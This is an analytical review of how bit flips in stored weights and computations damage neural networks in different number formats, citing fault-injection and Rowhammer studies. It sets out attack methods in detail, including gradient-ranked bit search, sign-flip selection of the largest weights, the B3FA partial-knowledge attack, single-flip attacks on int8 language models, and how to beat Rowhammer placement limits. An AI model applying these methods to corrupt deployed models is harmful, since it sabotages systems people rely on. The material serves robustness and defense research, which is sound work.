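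NaN is the exception. E4M3 stores 448 as 0 1111 110, and flipping the last mantissa bit gives 0 1111 111, which is NaN. In float32, the last mantissa bit is the least harmful one to flip. Any tensor whose largest weight maps exactly to 448 contains at least one weight that this flip would turn into NaN.

Six other stored magnitudes are one flip away from NaN: 1.875, 30, 120, 240, 352 and 416. In the example tensor these represent weights of about 0.002, 0.033, 0.13, 0.27, 0.39 and 0.46, so ordinary middle-sized weights are exposed too. A random flip will rarely hit the right bit in one of these weights, but an attacker who can choose the bit needs only one flip. Int8 has no NaN, so it lacks this weakness.

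The protection a released FP8 model gets therefore depends on how its developers set the scales, which the label "FP8" does not specify. If the largest weight in a tensor is stored as V, a flip can produce a finite value of at most 448/V times that weight. Software that leaves a safety margin by mapping a largest weight of 0.5 to 224 limits the result to twice that weight. Without scaling, a flip can turn 0.5 into 128, which is 256 times as large. Anyone with the model file can check the limit by comparing the largest stored magnitude in each tensor with 448. A separate scale for each channel or block tightens this limit, because the limit then depends on the largest weight in that smaller group. The scale is also stored, though, and a flip in it changes every weight that shares it.

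### Real flips in float16 weights

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) tested float16 weights with physical bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card, using five ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3.

They used four flips, each turning a 0 into a 1 at a fixed place in memory. For each flip, they moved the network to 50 random positions in memory, so that a different weight landed on the faulty bit each time, and reported the worst result. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's top prediction is right, averaged over the five networks.

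| Where the flip landed in the float16 weight | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit, first faulty location | 71.26% | 0.08% |
| Top exponent bit, second faulty location | 71.26% | 0.09% |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 71.26% | 71.24% |
| Mantissa bit 6 | 71.26% | 71.24% |

Both top-bit flips left the networks at about chance accuracy, so a single flip that multiplies a weight by 65,536 is enough to ruin them. The mantissa flips had almost no effect, even in the worst of 50 tries.

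Not every top-bit flip severely reduced accuracy. For one of the two harmful locations, the average relative accuracy drop was only 20% after two attempts and passed 99% after eight. Hong and colleagues found that 41% to 49% of the weights were vulnerable in float32 versions of the same five architectures. At that rate, two attempts should have damaged most of the networks. Fewer weights may be vulnerable in float16 because the flip multiplies them by a smaller factor, but five networks and one faulty location are too few to measure the proportion.

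The same attack did little damage to float32 versions of the networks because none of the flips hit a top exponent bit. That bit is in the second byte of a two-byte float16 weight and at the same position in the fourth byte of a four-byte float32 weight. The two flips that ruined the float16 networks must have fallen in the second byte of float32 weights, in the middle of the mantissa.

The few faulty memory locations in this experiment did not line up with float32's top exponent bits, and moving the network could not change that. The memory allocator places data in steps of 256 bytes, and a 256-byte shift changes which weight a flip hits but not which byte of the weight. The experiment therefore does not show that float32 is safer, and the researchers expect that a longer search would find a location that does line up.

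In the electromagnetic experiment by Breier and colleagues, float16 failed as badly as float32 despite its shorter exponent. This happened even though the pulses widened the range of the float16 weights only about 10^6-fold, compared with about 10^39-fold for float32.

The researchers also counted how often a pulse left bytes of all or nearly all ones, which helps explain the result. A float16 weight whose upper byte is 11111111 or 11111110 is always NaN, whatever the lower byte holds, because all five exponent bits are 1 and the mantissa is not zero. A float32 weight with the same upper byte may still be a finite number, though usually a useless one. A fault that corrupts whole bytes is more likely to fill a short exponent field with ones than a long one.

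### Float16 against bfloat16 in faulty arithmetic

The most direct comparisons of float16 with bfloat16 come from experiments on transient computation faults, which corrupt an intermediate result instead of a stored weight. The same exponent rule applies to intermediate results and weights, but intermediate results can be larger than 2, so their top exponent bit is less reliably 0. These experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about weights.

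Fang and colleagues ran five networks on an NVIDIA GPU and flipped one, two or four bits in the result of a single multiplication. They compared float16, bfloat16 and TF32, an NVIDIA format with eight exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. Bfloat16 was the most fragile. With four flips in bfloat16, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 93% to 85.9%, and that of the language model BERT fell from 81.6% to 78.6%. A U-Net that labels pixels lost 4.96% of its accuracy in relative terms with bfloat16, 2% with TF32 and 0.9% with float16. A game-playing network was barely affected in any format. The researchers calculated that bfloat16 was on average 3.97 times less resilient than float16 and 3.11 times less resilient than TF32.

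Bit flips caused errors less often in bfloat16 than in float16, but the errors were usually much larger. After one flip in the ResNet-18, the final sum stayed the same in 60% of the bfloat16 trials and 24% of the float16 trials. Fang and colleagues trace much of this to zeros, which are common among activations. Flipping the highest mantissa bit of a zero gives about 0.00003 in float16 but about 6 × 10^−39 in bfloat16, which disappears in the next addition.

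The gap between bfloat16 and TF32 is harder to explain, because both formats have eight exponent bits. Fang and colleagues point to bfloat16's higher ratio of exponent bits to mantissa bits. But the top exponent bit is one of 16 bits in bfloat16 and one of 19 in TF32, so a random flip is only about 1.2 times as likely to hit it, which cannot account for a 3.11-fold gap. The accuracy losses in TF32 were around one percentage point, and a ratio with such a small denominator varies a lot by chance.

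Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, extend the comparison to language models. They rank the formats by how well a model recovers from a fault, from best to worst, as quantized integers, float16, float32 and bfloat16. They work through an example to show why bfloat16 is worse than float16, but they give no accuracy figures for the other formats, so the size of the differences is unknown.

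The exponent rule predicts that float16 is more resilient than float32, but not that float32 is more resilient than bfloat16, since flipping the top exponent bit does the same damage in both. Float32 probably ranks higher because Huang and colleagues inject one flip per trial. If the position is random, the flip hits the top exponent bit twice as often in bfloat16, which has half as many bits. At a constant fault rate per bit, most of the gap between these two formats should disappear.

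Their bit-by-bit results for float16 are more detailed. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with a few billion weights, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and injected computation faults while the model was reading the prompt. Accuracy was 84.00% without faults and fell to 62.79% with flips at bit 14, the top exponent bit. Flips at the other positions left it between 80.46% and 92.89%. The apparent gains of up to almost nine points can only be noise, so differences among those other positions mean little. The drop at bit 14 is too large to be noise, and it also appeared on a second set of questions and in two other models.

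This one bit can account for nearly all of the average damage. If one flip in 16 lands on it and causes a 21-point loss, it contributes about 1.3 points to the average loss. Huang and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.29 points for faults in the same model, task and stage when the bit position was not fixed.

They also flipped bits in stored weights, but only in float16. On the same questions, flipping one bit in a weight while the model read the prompt cut accuracy from 84.00% to 81.67%. Averaged over 13 tasks, accuracy was 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two flips in the same weight.

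Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, also flipped two random bits in a single stored weight and sorted the model's wrong answers to math problems by the highest flipped bit. Bit 14 again accounted for the largest share. None of the trials in which both flipped bits were in the mantissa produced garbled answers, such as repeated or meaningless words.

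### FP8 in faulty training runs

The largest body of evidence on FP8 comes from training. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi and colleagues trained two small language models from scratch 7,664 times in float16, bfloat16 and FP8 while simulating a permanent defect in one of the 16 GPUs. The defect corrupted activations and gradients, sometimes thousands of times in one run, with error patterns taken from a detailed simulation of the chip. The results show how the formats handle large errors, but this kind of defect is very different from a single flip in a trained model's weights.

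Each finished model was judged by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text. The figures are for GPT-2 Small, the smaller model. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Format | Run crashed | Finished, but perplexity changed by more than 1% | Finished unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 16.7% | 11.0% | 72.3% |
| bfloat16 | 26.9% | 6.3% | 66.8% |
| FP8 | 41.9% | 0.5% | 57.6% |

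Tyagi and colleagues conclude that FP8 is the most resilient format and float16 the least, based on how widely the final perplexities spread. Among the runs that did not diverge, final perplexity was up to about 600% worse than the fault-free model's for float16, up to about 400% worse for bfloat16, and less than 1% worse for FP8. However, float16 had the largest share of runs that finished unharmed, followed by bfloat16 and then FP8.

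Both rankings are correct, because an error that overflows to NaN tends to stop the run, and a stopped run has no final perplexity to include in the comparison of finished models. The paper reports that faults in FP8 either do no lasting harm or end the run, and attributes this to the format's narrow range.

The explanation for bfloat16, that its float32-like range reduces the worst effect of a single corrupted bit, is less convincing because a wider exponent field makes the worst flip larger. Bfloat16 runs crash more often, as the exponent rule would predict, and those crashes leave fewer badly damaged models among the runs that finish.

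The better format depends on the consequences of a failure. A team can restart a crashed FP8 run from a checkpoint once it has found the faulty GPU. A float16 run is more likely to finish unharmed, but also more likely to produce a damaged model without a crash to warn the team. At the highest fault rate, the median float16 run had a perplexity of 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the 95th percentile was 192.4.

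## Why does an int8 network survive random flips but fail under chosen ones?

An int8 weight has no exponent, so no single flip can make it enormous. With the bits numbered from 0 for the lowest to 7 for the top one, flipping bit k adds or removes that bit's place value, so the weight changes by a fixed number of steps:

change in the weight = ± scale × 2^k

A single flip changes an int8 weight by at most 128 steps. If the scale is the tensor's largest magnitude divided by 127, as is usual, this is about 0.8% more than the largest weight's magnitude. The new code is still between −128 and 127, so the weight stays within the tensor's range unless the code is −128, which lies one step below it.

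The weight of 0.01 from the earlier example has the code 3 (00000011), with a scale of 0.5/127. These are its eight possible flips:

| Bit | Flip | New code | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (top) | 0 to 1 | −125 | −0.492 |
| 6 | 0 to 1 | 67 | 0.264 |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 35 | 0.138 |
| 4 | 0 to 1 | 19 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | 11 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 7 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 1 to 0 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 1 to 0 | 2 | 0.008 |

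In int8, the worst flip turns a weight of about 0.01 into about −0.49. With an input of 0.5, the neuron's sum changes by 0.25. With the same input, the error was 328 in float16 and 1.7 × 10^36 in float32. If the neuron's other products add up to a few units, the network will probably tolerate an error of 0.25.

The error from an int8 flip depends only on the bit's position and the scale, unlike the error from an exponent flip, which depends on how large the weight was. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight with the code 85, which a top-bit flip turns into −43. That is a change of 128 steps, the same as from 3 to −125.

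### One large weight raises the limit for the whole tensor

The bound is proportional to the largest weight that shares the scale, so a single outlier loosens it for all the others. Suppose the example tensor also contained one weight of 3. The scale would rise from 0.0039 to 3/127, or 0.024. The weight of 0.01 would round to code 0, and a top-bit flip would change that code to −128, which represents −3.02, six times the largest ordinary weight in magnitude. As in FP8, a separate scale for each channel would limit the effect.

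In *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) studied how many chosen flips reduce an image classifier to guessing. They later released one of their VGG-11 models. In *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) found that nearly all of that model's weights were close to zero, except for one weight per layer with a magnitude near 3. Ten flips were enough to break it. Five VGG-11 models that Hector and colleagues trained had no such outliers and needed between 43 and 113 flips on average.

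### Random flips rarely matter

Hong and colleagues measured how much low precision helps by flipping every bit, one at a time, in three versions of LeNet-5 and applying their 10% criterion.

| LeNet-5 version | Accuracy without flips | Vulnerable weights |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 99.24% | 30,686 of 62,598 (49.0%) |
| 8-bit | 99.03% | 0 of 62,600 |
| Binarized (−1 or 1) | 98.39% | 623 of 62,286 (1.0%) |

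Their 8-bit codes ran from 0 to 255 instead of −128 to 127, but the top bit still counts for 128 steps, so the same bound applies. In the binarized network, 570 of the 623 vulnerable weights were in the last layer and the first convolutional layer, which the method does not binarize. The test covers only single flips in one small network on an easy task.

In *One Flip Away from Chaos*, Gongye and Fei ran a similar test on real hardware. They compiled an int8 digit classifier for an AMD accelerator chip, flipped each bit of the compiled file in turn and ran the damaged model. In the part of the file that holds weights and biases, 0.33% of the bits, or about 15 of 4,544, caused a relative accuracy drop of 20% or more. They identify the top bits of the last layer's biases as the harmful ones. Flips in the scales did far more damage than flips in the weights.

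Larger networks tolerate many random flips at once. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) found that flipping 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18 lowered its ImageNet accuracy by about 0.6%. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) reports that a single flip in a quantized weight causes no observable loss 99% of the time, and that 100 random flips lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-20 by less than 1%. Abumandour and colleagues spread up to 64 random flips over all the bits of six int8 networks, and the median accuracy hardly changed in five of them. The same number of flips also rarely broke four quantized language models.

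If random flips harm a float32 VGG16 at the rate Hong and colleagues estimated, 100 of them would do serious harm in at least 73% of cases.

Int8 networks do so much better partly because random flips change few weights, and by limited amounts. A random flip changes a code by 32 steps on average, a quarter of the largest weight. The ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so 100 flips damage at most one in 117,000. Some of these errors raise a neuron's output and others lower it, so they partly cancel.

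The bound also makes it possible to prove that a small network is safe from single flips, because a single flip can change an int8 weight to only eight possible values, all known in advance. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that calculates the range of outputs a quantized network could give for a set of similar inputs if one bit flipped in any one weight or bias. If the correct answer scores highest across the whole range, no such flip can change it. They tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and could rule out harmful flips in most of them. By default the proof covers damage to one parameter, so it does not rule out an attack that spreads its flips over several.

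### Thirteen chosen flips

Rakin and colleagues needed a median of 13 chosen flips over five runs to reduce the same 8-bit ResNet-18 from 69.5% accuracy to below 0.2%, where chance is 0.1%. The model has 93.5 million weight bits, so this is about one bit in seven million. The starting accuracy of 69.8% in their abstract is for the floating-point model.

Each of the 13 errors stays within the int8 bound, so the damage has to come from how they combine. Random errors partly cancel, but the attacker chooses flips that all push the network toward wrong answers. The attacker also measures the effect of the earlier flips before choosing the next one. Yao and colleagues found that unplanned extra flips alongside the chosen ones reduced the damage.

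The damage also depends on which layer the flips hit. When Rakin and colleagues restricted 20 flips to the first layer of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 10.06%, which is about chance. With the 20 flips restricted to the last layer, accuracy was still 84.61%. An error in an early layer grows as later layers multiply it. But in a network made only of fully connected layers and trained with a low learning rate, Hector and colleagues found that the search put all its flips in the last layer.

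The broken int8 networks fail much like float32 networks with one huge weight. Yao and colleagues observed that the networks put nearly every image in a single class, which depended on the images used to choose the flips. When those images all came from one class, 18 flips made a ResNet-20 assign 99.63% of the test images to that class.

An attacker cannot find a harmful set of 13 bits by trial and error, because there are about 10^94 ways to choose 13 bits out of 93.5 million. Rakin and colleagues use gradients to narrow the search. The gradient of a weight measures how fast the network's error rises as the weight increases, and ordinary training software already computes it for every weight. Since bit k is worth 2^k steps, its gradient is the weight's gradient times scale × 2^k, with a minus sign for the top bit. To raise the error, the attacker wants the bit to be 1 if its gradient is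 positive and 0 if it is negative, and ranks the bits by gradient size. Because this is a straight-line estimate and a flip is a large jump, the attacker tries the best-ranked bit of each layer, measures the actual error and keeps the most harmful flip before ranking the bits again. In the ImageNet experiments, a batch of 256 images was enough for this search.

Within any one weight, the top bit always has the largest gradient, so the search tends to select top bits. Abumandour and colleagues mention a defense that, for this reason, protects only the top bits of int8 weights. Yao and colleagues list the memory positions of 51 flips from three attacks on a VGG-16, and 45 of them fall at the same place within their byte, presumably the top bit.

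### How many flips does it take?

The number of flips varies widely, even for the same architecture. The table compares two studies, with two authors in common, of 8-bit networks. Rakin and colleagues report medians of five runs, and Yao and colleagues report the fewest flips they found.

| Network and dataset | Rakin and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21 |
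| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 13 | 24 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 11 | 23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 11 | 23 |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | not tested | 2 |

Yao and colleagues allowed only flips that their test machine's memory could produce, but this restriction explains little of the difference. Without it, their ResNet-20 still needed 20 flips. Across their 12 combinations of network and dataset, the count ranged from 2 to 24. Abumandour and colleagues later ran Rakin and colleagues' search on six int8 networks, and four of them fell to chance accuracy within 6 to 19 flips. They also cite He and colleagues' mean of 28 flips for one ResNet-20.

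Hector and colleagues argue that such counts are a poor measure of robustness. They trained ResNet-20 and VGG-11 five times each, changing only the random seed, and attacked every copy five times. The table gives the lowest and highest average among the five copies.

| Accuracy the attacker wants to reach | Flips for ResNet-20 | Flips for VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.6 to 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 to 6.6 | 6.6 to 9.0 |
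| 25% | 3.6 to 12.4 | 13.2 to 19.6 |
| 11% (about chance) | 7.0 to 27.4 | 42.6 to 113.2 |

Changing only the seed changed the flip count for ResNet-20 by a factor of four, which is more than the whole difference between the two earlier studies. Most of the flips also come after accuracy has already fallen sharply. The most robust VGG-11 fell to 25% accuracy after about 20 flips, and the attack needed more than 90 further flips to bring it down to 11%. A classifier with 25% accuracy is already useless, so counting flips until accuracy reaches chance overstates how many an attacker needs. Hector and colleagues recommend reporting flip counts at several accuracy levels and limiting the number of flips, which most studies don't do.

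The search can also miss better attacks. Hector and colleagues built a small digit classifier with one convolutional layer followed by fully connected layers. The standard search put almost all its flips in the last layer. When they restricted the search to the first layer, it needed over 50 fewer flips to reduce accuracy to 20%. The search looks only one flip ahead, so it cannot identify a set of flips that does most of its damage in combination.

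For both reasons, published flip counts are better read as upper limits. A network that took 100 flips to reach chance accuracy may fail in practice after 10, and a better search might find fewer. This also weakens claims for defenses that raise the count modestly. In Yao and colleagues' test, for example, a normal ResNet-20 fell to 10.92% accuracy after 21 flips and one with doubled width fell to 14.19% after 30, an improvement smaller than the difference between two seeds.

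### What each extra flip costs the attacker

Needing 28 flips instead of one is a real obstacle if the attacker can flip only certain bits of the memory. In a Rowhammer attack, the vulnerable cells are few and fixed, so the attacker finds them beforehand and then tries to get the right part of the model stored on top of them. Abumandour and colleagues calculate the chance of success for r exact bits, each on a different 4,096-byte page of the model:

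P = (1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r

Here p is the share of memory bits that can flip, and m is the number of page-sized slots the attacker has tested. The formula divides these slots evenly among the r chosen bits, so each bit has m/r candidates. A slot is suitable if it has a flippable cell at the chosen bit's exact position within its page. The chance that no candidate is suitable is (1 − p)^(m/r). The chance of placing one bit is one minus this, and all r placements have to succeed.

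With 1 GiB of tested memory, m is 262,144. The researchers consider densities as low as 0.01 flippable bits per million. An earlier survey they cite found between 0.11 and 2,065 per million on 40 memory modules, with a median of 33.

| Exact bits needed | Chance at 0.01 per million | Chance at 33 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26% | 99.98% |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10^−6 | 97% |
| 7 | 1 × 10^−24 | 9% |
| 13 | 9 × 10^−49 | 0.008% |
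| 28 | 2 × 10^−113 | 8 × 10^−17 |

By this formula, int8 makes an attack far harder. At the median density, an attacker's chance of success falls from near certainty when the attack needs one exact bit to almost zero when it needs 28.

But the result at 33 per million depends heavily on dividing the slots among the bits, which an attacker has no reason to do because any slot can hold any page. At this density, about 8.7 of the 262,144 slots suit each chosen bit, and different bits nearly always have different suitable slots. If every bit can use any slot, the chance becomes (1 − (1 − p)^m)^r, which is 99.5% for 28 bits. At 0.01 per million, the same formula gives 5 × 10^−73, so the attack is still hopeless.

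At ordinary densities, a more serious obstacle is that chosen bits often share a page. A page can be in only one slot at a time, so two chosen bits on the same page need a slot with flippable cells at both positions. At 33 flippable cells per million, the chance that 1 GiB contains such a slot is about 0.03%. Abumandour and colleagues simulated this problem at densities from 0.01 to 10 per million. Attacks that fixed their list of bits in advance could land at most one flip per page, and they never reduced any of the six int8 networks to chance accuracy.

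### Choosing among the bits that can flip

An attacker can avoid most of this penalty by looking for harmful flips only among the bits that the memory can flip. At each step, Yao and colleagues go down the gradient ranking to the first bit for which a suitable slot is still free, then recalculate the ranking. They choose at most one bit per page. For their ResNet-20, this restriction required only one extra flip.

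A network has many different sets of harmful bits. Yao and colleagues found three separate sets for the same VGG-16, with 13, 18 and 20 flips. They also attacked it ten times in a row, each time treating the bits found in earlier rounds as protected, and the later attacks were not noticeably weaker. An exact-placement calculation assumes that the attacker needs one particular set, so it overestimates the protection.

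The attack can fail when flippable bits are very rare. Yao and colleagues' memory module had about 600,000 flippable bits, and they repeated the search with random samples of 10%, 1% and 0.1% of them. With the smallest sample, about 600 bits, AlexNet and VGG-11 still fell to chance accuracy, but VGG-16 did not. ResNet-20 fell only to 15.75% accuracy with the 1% sample, and the attack on it failed with the 0.1% sample. Its 270,000 weights fill only about 66 pages, so each flippable cell can affect few of them.

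Abumandour and colleagues simulated an even lower density of 0.01 flippable bits per million, or about 86 bits in 1 GiB of memory. Yao and colleagues' method still landed flips at this density, but the available bits were not harmful enough to reduce any of the six networks to chance accuracy. Abumandour and colleagues' own attack, which targets biases and other high-precision tensors instead of the int8 weights, succeeded in up to 84% of runs on the same simulated memory.

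## What does a flipped sign bit do in each format?

The first bit of a floating-point weight holds the sign and nothing else, so flipping it turns w into −w and changes the weight by 2|w|. Engineers also call the top bit of an int8 code its sign bit, but because that bit counts for −128 in two's complement, flipping it does not negate the weight. It moves every weight by the same 128 steps:

new code = q − 128 if q is 0 or more, and q + 128 if q is negative

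The sign still changes, but the magnitude goes from |q| to 128 − |q|, so small weights become large and large weights become small. Only the codes 64 and −64 change sign without changing magnitude.

The table applies this to two weights from the earlier example tensor: 0.01, and the largest weight, 0.5.

| Encoding | 0.01 after the flip | Size of the change | 0.5 after the flip | Size of the change |
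|---|---|---|---|---|
| All floating-point formats, including FP8 | about −0.01 | about 0.02 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| int8, two's complement | −0.492 | 0.504 | −0.004 | 0.504 |
| int4, two's complement | −0.571 | 0.571 | −0.071 | 0.571 |
| int8, sign-magnitude | −0.012 | 0.024 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

A floating-point sign flip therefore matters only for large weights. In int8, the flip changes the small weight by 43 times its stored value and the large one by about its stored value. The formats differ most for a weight of exactly zero, the most common value in a heavily pruned network. A floating-point zero becomes −0, which behaves like zero in a sum, while the int8 code 0 becomes −128.

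For the largest weight, 0.5, a floating-point sign flip changes the value by 1.0, about twice as much as any single int8 flip can change a weight in this tensor.

### Integers with a separate sign

In sign-magnitude, the integer encoding in the last row of the table, flipping the first bit negates the weight, as it does in floating point. That bit gives only the sign, and the other seven hold a magnitude from 0 to 127, so −3 is 10000011 rather than the two's complement 11111101.

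In sign-magnitude, the worst flip for a small weight is in the top magnitude bit, worth 64 steps. It turns 0.01 into 0.264, compared with −0.492 in two's complement. Since most weights in a tensor are small, this encoding would roughly halve the worst error for most of them. Sign-magnitude is worse for codes above 64 in magnitude, because flipping the sign bit negates the weight and changes it by more than 128 steps, up to 254 for the largest codes. An attacker who can pick the largest weights would therefore cause larger errors than in two's complement.

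### Why attackers choose sign bits

A floating-point weight keeps its magnitude after a sign flip. It cannot become infinity or NaN, and it stays within any range symmetric around zero, so a check for abnormally large weights does not detect the flip. An int8 weight also stays within its normal range unless its code was 0.

The attacker also needs little or no test data to choose a floating-point sign bit. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv justify this with an estimate from the literature on pruning. At the end of training, a small change in any one weight hardly affects the network's error, because training has already moved the weight to where the slope is about zero. What remains is the curvature H, which measures how quickly the error grows as the weight moves away from that point. A change of −2w then raises the error by about:

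½ × H × (−2w)² = 2Hw²

If the weights in a layer have similar curvature, flipping the sign bits of the largest weights does the most harm, and anyone with the model file can find those weights by sorting by magnitude. The formula is accurate only for small changes, and negating a layer's largest weight is a large change, so the formula helps rank weights but does not predict how much damage a flip does.

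### One flip or several in image classifiers

Hong and colleagues concluded that a sign flip cannot do severe damage in float32. They reasoned that trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, so the flip changes a weight by at most 2. But they tested sign bits only in small digit classifiers. A change of 1 or 2 is also large in a layer whose other weights are around 0.01.

Galil and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet classifiers. Their simplest method negates the weights with the largest magnitudes in a network's first ten layers. It uses no images and doesn't require running the network. The table gives the relative accuracy drop for six of the networks.

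| Network | 1 flip | 2 flips | 5 flips | 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MnasNet 0.5 | 97.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ShuffleNetV2 0.5 | 90.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 22.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.7% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.7% | 5.3% | 12.5% | 28.4% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 22.2% |

In the bottom three networks, the damage from a single flip stays below Hong and colleagues' 10% threshold. Results for the top three, all compact designs for phones and other small devices, contradict their conclusion. Network size alone does not explain this, since Galil and colleagues compared small and large networks within five families and found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability.

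The choice of weights matters more than the number of flips. Negating up to 100,000 random weights caused no consistent loss of accuracy in many of the networks, although 16 networks lost at least half their accuracy. The layer also matters. In the standard-width ShuffleNetV2, the largest weights are in late layers, and negating the largest weight in the network lowered accuracy by 0.13%, while negating the largest weight in the first ten layers lowered it by 93.9%.

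Two flips can also cancel out. An early convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over the image, and many of these detect edges by subtracting one side of a patch from the other. Negating one large weight ruins the detector, but negating a second in the same kernel may restore it with its direction reversed. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips lowered accuracy by 81%. A third flip in the same kernel as the second reduced the accuracy loss to 47%, while a third flip in a different kernel raised it to 94%. The method therefore allows only one flip per kernel.

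A variant of the method runs one forward and backward pass on random noise and adds the resulting gradients to the ranking. With this variant, one flip lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.4%. Other ResNet-50 results are less certain because the paper reports conflicting drops for the simple method after eight flips, 99.7% in one table and 40.8% in another.

The conflicting sign-flip figures for ResNet-50 affect the paper's claim that sign flips usually do more damage than top-exponent flips in image classifiers. After ten flips, sign bits did more damage in six of the 11 networks compared, and exponent bits in five. ResNet-50 is one of the six, with a drop of 99.7% from sign flips and 70.9% from exponent flips. If the sign-flip drop is really 51.9%, as in the table above, exponent bits did more damage in six networks and sign bits in five. The two kinds of flip look about equally harmful in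 this test. The exponent flips may have done less damage than the arithmetic suggests because the method picks the largest weights, and some of these may be above 2, where flipping the top exponent bit shrinks the weight.

### Int8 sign flips with partial knowledge of the weights

The same attack should work differently on int8 weights, where flipping the top bit sends the largest weights almost to zero. Galil and colleagues label one set of results as int8, but the attack figures are identical to those they list for full-precision models. Their procedure replaces w with −w, so the results are better evidence about floating point than about int8.

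*A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (Ghavami, Sadati et al., 2024) presents B3FA, an attack designed around two's-complement arithmetic. B3FA scores each filter, the group of weights that produces one output channel, by the square root of the sum of its squared weights divided by the number of weights. It takes the highest-scoring filter, flips the top bit of its largest weight, recalculates the score and repeats. The largest weights have codes of roughly 96 to 127 in magnitude, so the flip leaves them within 32 steps of zero, in effect deleting them.

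B3FA needs no images and only some of the weights' bits, which the researchers assume an attacker has read through another hardware weakness. Most weights are close to zero, and in two's complement, small positive numbers begin with a run of zeros and small negative numbers with a run of ones. To guess the missing bits, B3FA therefore fills in zeros if the known sign is positive and ones if it is negative. If the sign is missing too, it chooses whichever sign gives the smaller magnitude.

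For a MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, the researchers report these results:

| Share of the weights the attacker recovered | Flips | Accuracy (69.84% without flips) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 8.1% |
| 60% | 20 | about 50% |
| 60% | 100 | about 8% |

A larger ResNet50 with 60% of its weights recovered still had about 40% accuracy after 100 flips, down from about 75%.

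On the ResNet50, Ghavami and colleagues also compared B3FA with the gradient search by Rakin and colleagues. With 90% of the weights recovered, 100 flips chosen by the gradient search lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, while 20 chosen by B3FA lowered it by 44. The comparison favors B3FA because the researchers filled in the gradient search's missing bits at random. Some of those were top bits, so the search ranked bits on a model that was already badly damaged. With all the weights known, the two attacks did comparable damage, even though B3FA used no images.

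B3FA still needs flips at exact positions. In Abumandour and colleagues' simulations of memory with 0.01 flippable bits per million, it never reduced accuracy to chance.

### Language models

Galil and colleagues also attacked three floating-point language models and tested them on 50 competition mathematics problems. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, negating two weights in two different experts cut accuracy from 78% to 0%. The model repeated one sentence instead of solving the problem. Each expert processes only some of the text, but the researchers think the damage spreads because the model uses its representations of earlier words to process later ones.

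The other two models needed more flips. Qwen3-4B lost only 2.3% of its accuracy after 30 flips in its first five blocks, but all of it after 14 flips chosen from the whole network, the reverse of the pattern in ShuffleNetV2. Nemotron Nano 8B lost all its accuracy after 32 flips, or 17 with the one-pass variant. After 100 random sign flips, Qwen3-4B scored 80%, down from 86%, and Nemotron scored 92%, down from 94%. A single chosen flip in a top exponent bit reduced all three models to 0%, so attacking the sign bit is less effective in these models.

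Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, found that very few top-bit flips can also break int8 language models. Their attack picks the layer that most changes the spread of the activations passing through it. It then gives each weight in that layer a score:

score = |w| × size of the input that the weight multiplies

The attack flips the top bits of the highest-scoring weights one at a time and keeps the most damaging flip. One flip reduced Llama-2-7B's MMLU accuracy from 41.4% to 22.9%, about chance, and Mistral-7B's from 58.9% to 24.1%. Qwen3-8B needed six flips. 100 random flips did not harm Llama-2-7B, even when they all fell in the most sensitive layer.

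The score fits floating-point arithmetic better than int8. Negating a weight changes the neuron's sum by 2|w| times the input, whereas an int8 top-bit flip changes it by 128 × scale × input, whatever the weight's size. In int8, the input is therefore the most important part of the score. Language models have a few activations far larger than the rest, and multiplying a bounded weight error by one of these can still give a very large error. This probably explains why a single int8 flip can ruin a language model, while the ResNet-18 classifier from the previous section needed about 13 flips.

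An independent test of these selection methods found less dramatic results. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) took the top 64 bits that each of five methods chose in three int8 language models and flipped them one at a time. The table shows how many flips out of 64 caused a relative drop of at least 10% in MMLU accuracy.

| How the method chooses bits | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
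|---|---|---|---|
| Galil and colleagues, largest weights | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Galil and colleagues, one pass on random input | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| Almalky and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Rakin and colleagues, gradient search on real text | 4 | 5 | 45 |
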